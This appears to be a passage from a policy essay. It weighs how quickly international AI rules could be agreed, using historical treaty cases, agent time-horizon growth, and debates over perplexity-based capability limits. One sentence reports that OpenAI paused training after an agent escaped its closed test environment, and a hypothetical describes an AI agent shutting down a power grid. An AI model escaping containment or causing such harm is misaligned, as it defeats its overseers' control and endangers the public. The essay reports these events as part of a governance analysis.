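| Wait | Months | Doublings if d = 4.3 | Growth | Doublings if d = 7 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
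| US–Russian nuclear limits, so far | 10 | 2.3 | 5 times | 1.4 | 3 times |
| Exchange rates, to settled practice | 19 | 4.4 | 21 times | 2.7 | 7 times |
| Exchange rates, to agreement | 53 | 12.3 | 5,100 times | 7.6 | 190 times |
| Exchange rates, to legal force | 79 | 18.4 | 340,000 times | 11.3 | 2,500 times |

Suppose agents start with a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach about 340 hours after 19 months, or roughly two months of full-time work. After 53 months, it would be some 82,000 hours, or 41 years of work for one person.

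Nobody can time a person on a 41-year task, and METR already considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the lower rows are not reliable forecasts of what agents will do in 2031 or 2033. They still suggest that a negotiator who starts work today on a treaty that will take five years to negotiate has little idea what it will have to regulate.

The rate may change. *METR time horizons now 10x year* interprets the January update as tenfold growth a year, which would make d about 3.6 months, but predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. Forecasters have also been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month after making her forecasts for software engineering,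 she thought they were much too conservative.

### Two fast responses to a shock

Governments reacted much faster to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 and the financial crash of 2008 than to most of the twelve vacuums. No central rule had lapsed in either case, so the response time is counted from the accident or the crash.

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. On 26 September the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across a border, and the other sets terms for requesting and giving help.

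Much of the work was already done. The IAEA had existed since 1957, with a technical staff and a governing board that could convene experts quickly. It had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. That summer, government experts turned these guidelines into two treaty texts in under four weeks. The Soviet Union had the most to hide, but its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called for an early-warning system in May. The notification convention needed only three states' consent to take effect, and it did so in October.

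The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and on 2 April 2009 the leaders of the G20 created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the world's financial system. They mostly enlarged the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 had set up in 1999. The new board took over the forum's secretariat in Basel and its unfinished work, including 67 recommendations the forum had issued five months before Lehman failed. No parliament had to ratify anything, because the board is not based on a treaty and its recommendations do not bind its members.

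| Response | What it asks for | Months from shock to agreement | Months from shock to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification convention | Tell other countries about an accident | 5 | 6 |
| Nuclear assistance convention | Cooperate on emergency help | 5 | 10 |
| Financial Stability Board | Monitor risks and recommend changes | 6½ | 6½ |
| Basel III banking standards | Banks must hold more capital | 24 | 51 |
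| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Countries must regulate their nuclear plants and submit to peer review | 98 | 126 |

Governments agreed quickly when they asked little of one another. Reporting an accident causes a country some embarrassment, but rules on running a power station affect its energy supply and budget. The nuclear safety convention took more than eight years to agree, although the same organisation handled it and the same disaster had prompted it. Even so, it contains few detailed technical requirements.

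These two shocks are also famous because they led to treaties. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to no comparable treaty. After the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020, its members took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement.

### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that binding global rules may become possible only after an AI crisis. They think better summits and clearer principles will not help while the main players want different things. The United States has no incentive to restrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training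 processes. Smaller powers worry about losing access to the technology and have grown less keen on strict rules.

They argue that a crisis could change this by forcing leaders to decide quickly and making it harder for any one of them to block a deal. Their examples include AI failures that freeze financial markets and an autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target and sets off a conflict. They don't want a crisis, and they warn that past crises often produced rules, but not reliably good ones. In their case studies of the 2008 crash, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19, the response worked best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already existed.

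They therefore want governments to prepare treaty texts in separable parts, with definitions of unacceptable risks already agreed. They also want governments to give their AI safety institutes emergency powers, with the conditions for using them set in advance, and to fund tools that can shut down a model.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that no arrangement would satisfy all the AI powers. He argues that many safety advocates treat international AI governance as a coordination problem, like two radio stations choosing between two frequencies, where negotiators only need to find an arrangement that suits everyone. But the United States wants almost nothing from other countries on AI, and countries that followed a Chinese initiative would risk losing American chips and models. Other governments have too little leverage or expertise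 to lead.

He adds that governments will change their minds about AI during any long negotiation. The EU AI Act began as a technical law about consumer products. When AI became a major political issue, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had made the early compromises. The new negotiators had little reason to trust those compromises, and the act almost failed. AI talks as long as those on exchange rates could go through several such reversals.

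Leicht expects rules to come "a posteriori", as narrow reactions to events. He cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the powers signed when Britain could no longer afford to keep building warships and the United States had little need for more. He also cites the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and won the support of China and Russia, but did not last. He points to the Treaty of Versailles as a warning about what leaders can produce under pressure.

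The most serious reply to both arguments is that some disasters would leave nobody able to write rules afterwards. Researchers who fear losing control of superintelligent systems have therefore drafted an agreement that would ban dangerous AI research before any such system exists. They concede that the political will for it is missing, which is also the starting point for Leicht and the Chatham House researchers. If their fear is justified, waiting for a crisis is a bad plan, even if agreement is unlikely to come before one.

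A crisis might also push governments apart. If an AI agent shut down an American power grid and seemed to have come from China, Washington could impose sanctions long before anyone established what had happened. Wilkinson and colleagues recognise the danger of blaming the wrong party. To speed up agreement, the crisis would also have to hurt the governments able to act on it, which the coffee price collapse of 1989 did not.

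In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though no catastrophe had forced them to. Their agreement tests Leicht's view. He could answer that he expected this kind of narrow bargain between two powers, and that a channel doesn't limit anything. That answer holds up for limits on AI, but it is weaker for reporting. Once both sides want to report incidents, they gain by using the same scale of severity, and choosing a scale is much more like choosing radio frequencies. The naval treaty also suggests that a crisis isn't strictly necessary. No naval disaster preceded it, but the race had become too expensive for Britain.

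### A deal that others join

Negotiations with fewer parties usually reach agreement faster. In Moser and Rose's study of trade deals, each doubling of the number of partners cut the chance of concluding a deal in a given month by about 36 percent. If AI talks followed the same pattern, a negotiation among 32 parties would be about a sixth as likely to conclude in a given month as one between two.

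A deal between the main powers speeds up the last stage of negotiations, but reaching that deal takes longest, as the exchange-rate talks show. France and the United States needed 51 months from the breakdown to settle their differences. The other governments then endorsed the new Article IV within two months.

China and the United States are still at the beginning of that stage. President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety about a week after he and Xi met in Washington, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida, the Associated Press reported in September. They have no draft on limits to discuss there. Even if they reached a deal, other countries might resist it, as Mexico did when it left the North American radio talks. Those countries would have less power to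 obstruct a deal than Mexico had, because few of them have companies that build frontier models.

### Rules for the meantime

An interim rule shortens the time without any rule, and the length of that gap matters more to the public than the date of a treaty. An interim rule works best if it has no fixed end. The North American radio agreement and New START both expired with no successor ready, whereas the US government could keep extending its contract with ICANN until a replacement was finished.

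Around the start of October 2026, Trump announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies that could serve as an interim rule for American developers. The leaders promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A legally binding version would resemble the continental European currency arrangement after 1973, with a firm rule inside one bloc and none between it and its rivals.

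A rule that applies to only some competitors puts them at a disadvantage, and few companies will accept that repeatedly. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing it. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and argued that careful labs need shared rules so they don't fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

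Interim rules can also delay lasting ones by making the wait easier to tolerate. A government that mainly wants some protection soon should still favor interim rules. One that wants a treaty might set a date to review them, but keep them in force whatever the outcome.

### Ready drafts

The two Chernobyl conventions are good evidence that preparing drafts helps, but other cases count against it. European governments had a complete frequency plan in 1939, yet they negotiated another one after the war. Governments also soon set aside the Committee of Twenty's *Outline of Reform* for the monetary system. A draft saves the weeks or months it takes to write a text, but not the years governments spend deciding who should give way.

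Leicht thinks most current proposals are unsuitable because they assume a long period for building institutions and a political climate that won't last. He wants short, modular texts that use the language of existing policy fields, so that leaders in a "2am top-level crisis meeting" can adopt one part without the rest. Such texts would satisfy fewer experts, since each would leave out the risk that some of them fear most.

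Draft rules for AI also go out of date quickly. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the agents' time horizon grows almost sevenfold in a year, so any fixed number in a draft may be obsolete before a crisis comes. A duty to report an escape from a test environment would stay useful longer than a duty that applies above a set score. But rules about capability need some kind of score, and developers only began arguing publicly about which one to use in November 2026.

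### Agreed measurements

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model gives a probability, p, to the fragment of text that actually comes next. Over N fragments, or tokens, its average loss is

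L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>

and its perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower scores are better.

OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 over the same period.

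On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, added a plan for limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would cross each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. As Constantin points out, the plan does not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

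Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. A limit on loss alone would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He also thinks the measure is easy to game.

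Different labs' scores are also hard to compare, because each lab tests on its own code and may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 1.25. A regulator who saw only the averages would think the first model was better. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the labs would still need a common test text that none of them had used in training.

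Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures include a long flat stretch, with similar scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 despite the almost three years between them. Agents' time horizons doubled several times in that period, but inspectors who watched only the loss would have reported little change.

Pachocki's proposal allows for measurements besides loss, which partly answers Kaplan's main objection. Ajeya Cotra supports publishing the scores and calls perplexity a natural basis for limits. Mowshowitz thinks publishing them would be useful even if labs can't compare scores at first, because the change between a single company's successive models is informative. Perplexity may also work better than computing power, which the EU uses to decide which models face its stricter duties, because developers are getting more out of the same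 number of chips.

The choice of measure partly determines who has to slow down. A limit on loss would weigh most on a lab whose strength is pretraining, and a limit on task length on one that is good at building agents. American and European negotiators in the Committee of Twenty had the same problem when they disagreed over which indicator should show that a country had to act. Agreed measurements would make talks shorter and their results easier to check, but labs and governments will bargain over them as hard as they would over the limits. Kaplan's post also mentions placing outside evaluators inside the labs, which would make any measure harder to game.

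### Where the analogies fail

Governments ran the monetary system and could change it through their own central banks, but private companies control most frontier AI. That could make agreement quicker, since a handful of companies matter most and they need no parliament to ratify their promises. Some are asking for outside control. OpenAI wants an international body that could slow AI development, and Anthropic has called for the option to pause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. OpenAI's *AI policy window* warns that time to establish lasting safeguards is running out. But a company can drop a promise as quickly as it made it, and limits that stop everyone at a given level would suit the companies already there. Oil companies and internet engineers kept to private rules because they would have lost customers or connections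 by leaving, whereas a developer that leaves a safety agreement may gain customers.

Cheating is also easier to hide in AI than in most of the older fields. Anyone with a receiver could hear a station on the wrong frequency, traders saw exchange rates every day, and satellites could count missile silos. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. Leicht acknowledges technical progress on verification but doubts that it would satisfy governments as suspicious as these. Inspectors might need access to model weights, or at least to facts such as a model's size, which companies and governments want to keep secret. Earlier agreements on civilian technology mostly avoided this problem because they did not involve security secrets. Leicht therefore thinks AI rules would resemble disarmament treaties, which have been hard to reach and enforce.

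The military uses of AI make the comparison with Chernobyl less encouraging. The notification convention let governments choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and power stations are fairly easy to tell apart from bombs. But the same AI model can find software flaws for a bank's security team and for an intelligence agency, so an agreement that exempted military use could exempt the most capable models altogether.

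The largest difference may be what the leader expects to win. Nobody thought a good radio frequency would bring permanent supremacy, but Wilkinson and colleagues describe the prize in AI as a national strategic advantage that rivals could not match. In the war-of-attrition model, a bigger gap between winning and losing means a longer wait, and a government that thinks it is about to pull ahead for good has little reason to settle. It might be wrong about its lead or about whether it could control what it had built. If both governments came to doubt that they could control their systems, each would expect to lose more by continuing to race, and under the same model they would reach a deal sooner.

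### A range with conditions

How long agreement takes depends on what governments are trying to agree on and what has just happened to them. The doublings below use the 4.3-month estimate and are less meaningful over longer periods.

| If... | Nearest cases | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shock hurts the main powers, and a narrow text and a body to run it are ready | Chernobyl conventions, Financial Stability Board | 5 to 7 from the shock | 1 to 2 |
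| Two powers negotiate a modest text without a shock, and others join later | Average trade deals | 18 to 28 from the start of talks | 4 to 7 |
| Developers settle into a common practice without a treaty | Exchange rates, oil pricing | 19 to 39 from the breakdown | 4 to 9 |
| Many governments negotiate binding duties on how the technology is built or run | Exchange rates, nuclear safety | 53 to 98 to agreement, 79 to 126 to legal force | 12 to 23, then 18 to 29 |
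| A main power prefers to have no rule | WTO appeals | No upper limit | – |

These rows describe different agreements, so more than one could happen. Governments could adopt an incident-reporting rule within months of an accident and still be arguing about capability limits ten years later. Similarly, they adopted a convention on notification of nuclear accidents long before one on nuclear safety.

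As of December 2026, the last row fits capability limits best because Trump has rejected global regulation. Incident reporting is closer to the second row because Washington and Beijing have agreed to it in principle. They have published no text, so it is debatable whether the 18 to 28 months have started.

The third row needs the most caution. Exporters copied the oil formula because it made each exporter's oil easier to sell. Developers might copy a common safety-test format for a similar reason if customers or insurers began to ask for it. A limit on capability is different because the first company to exceed it could gain the most.
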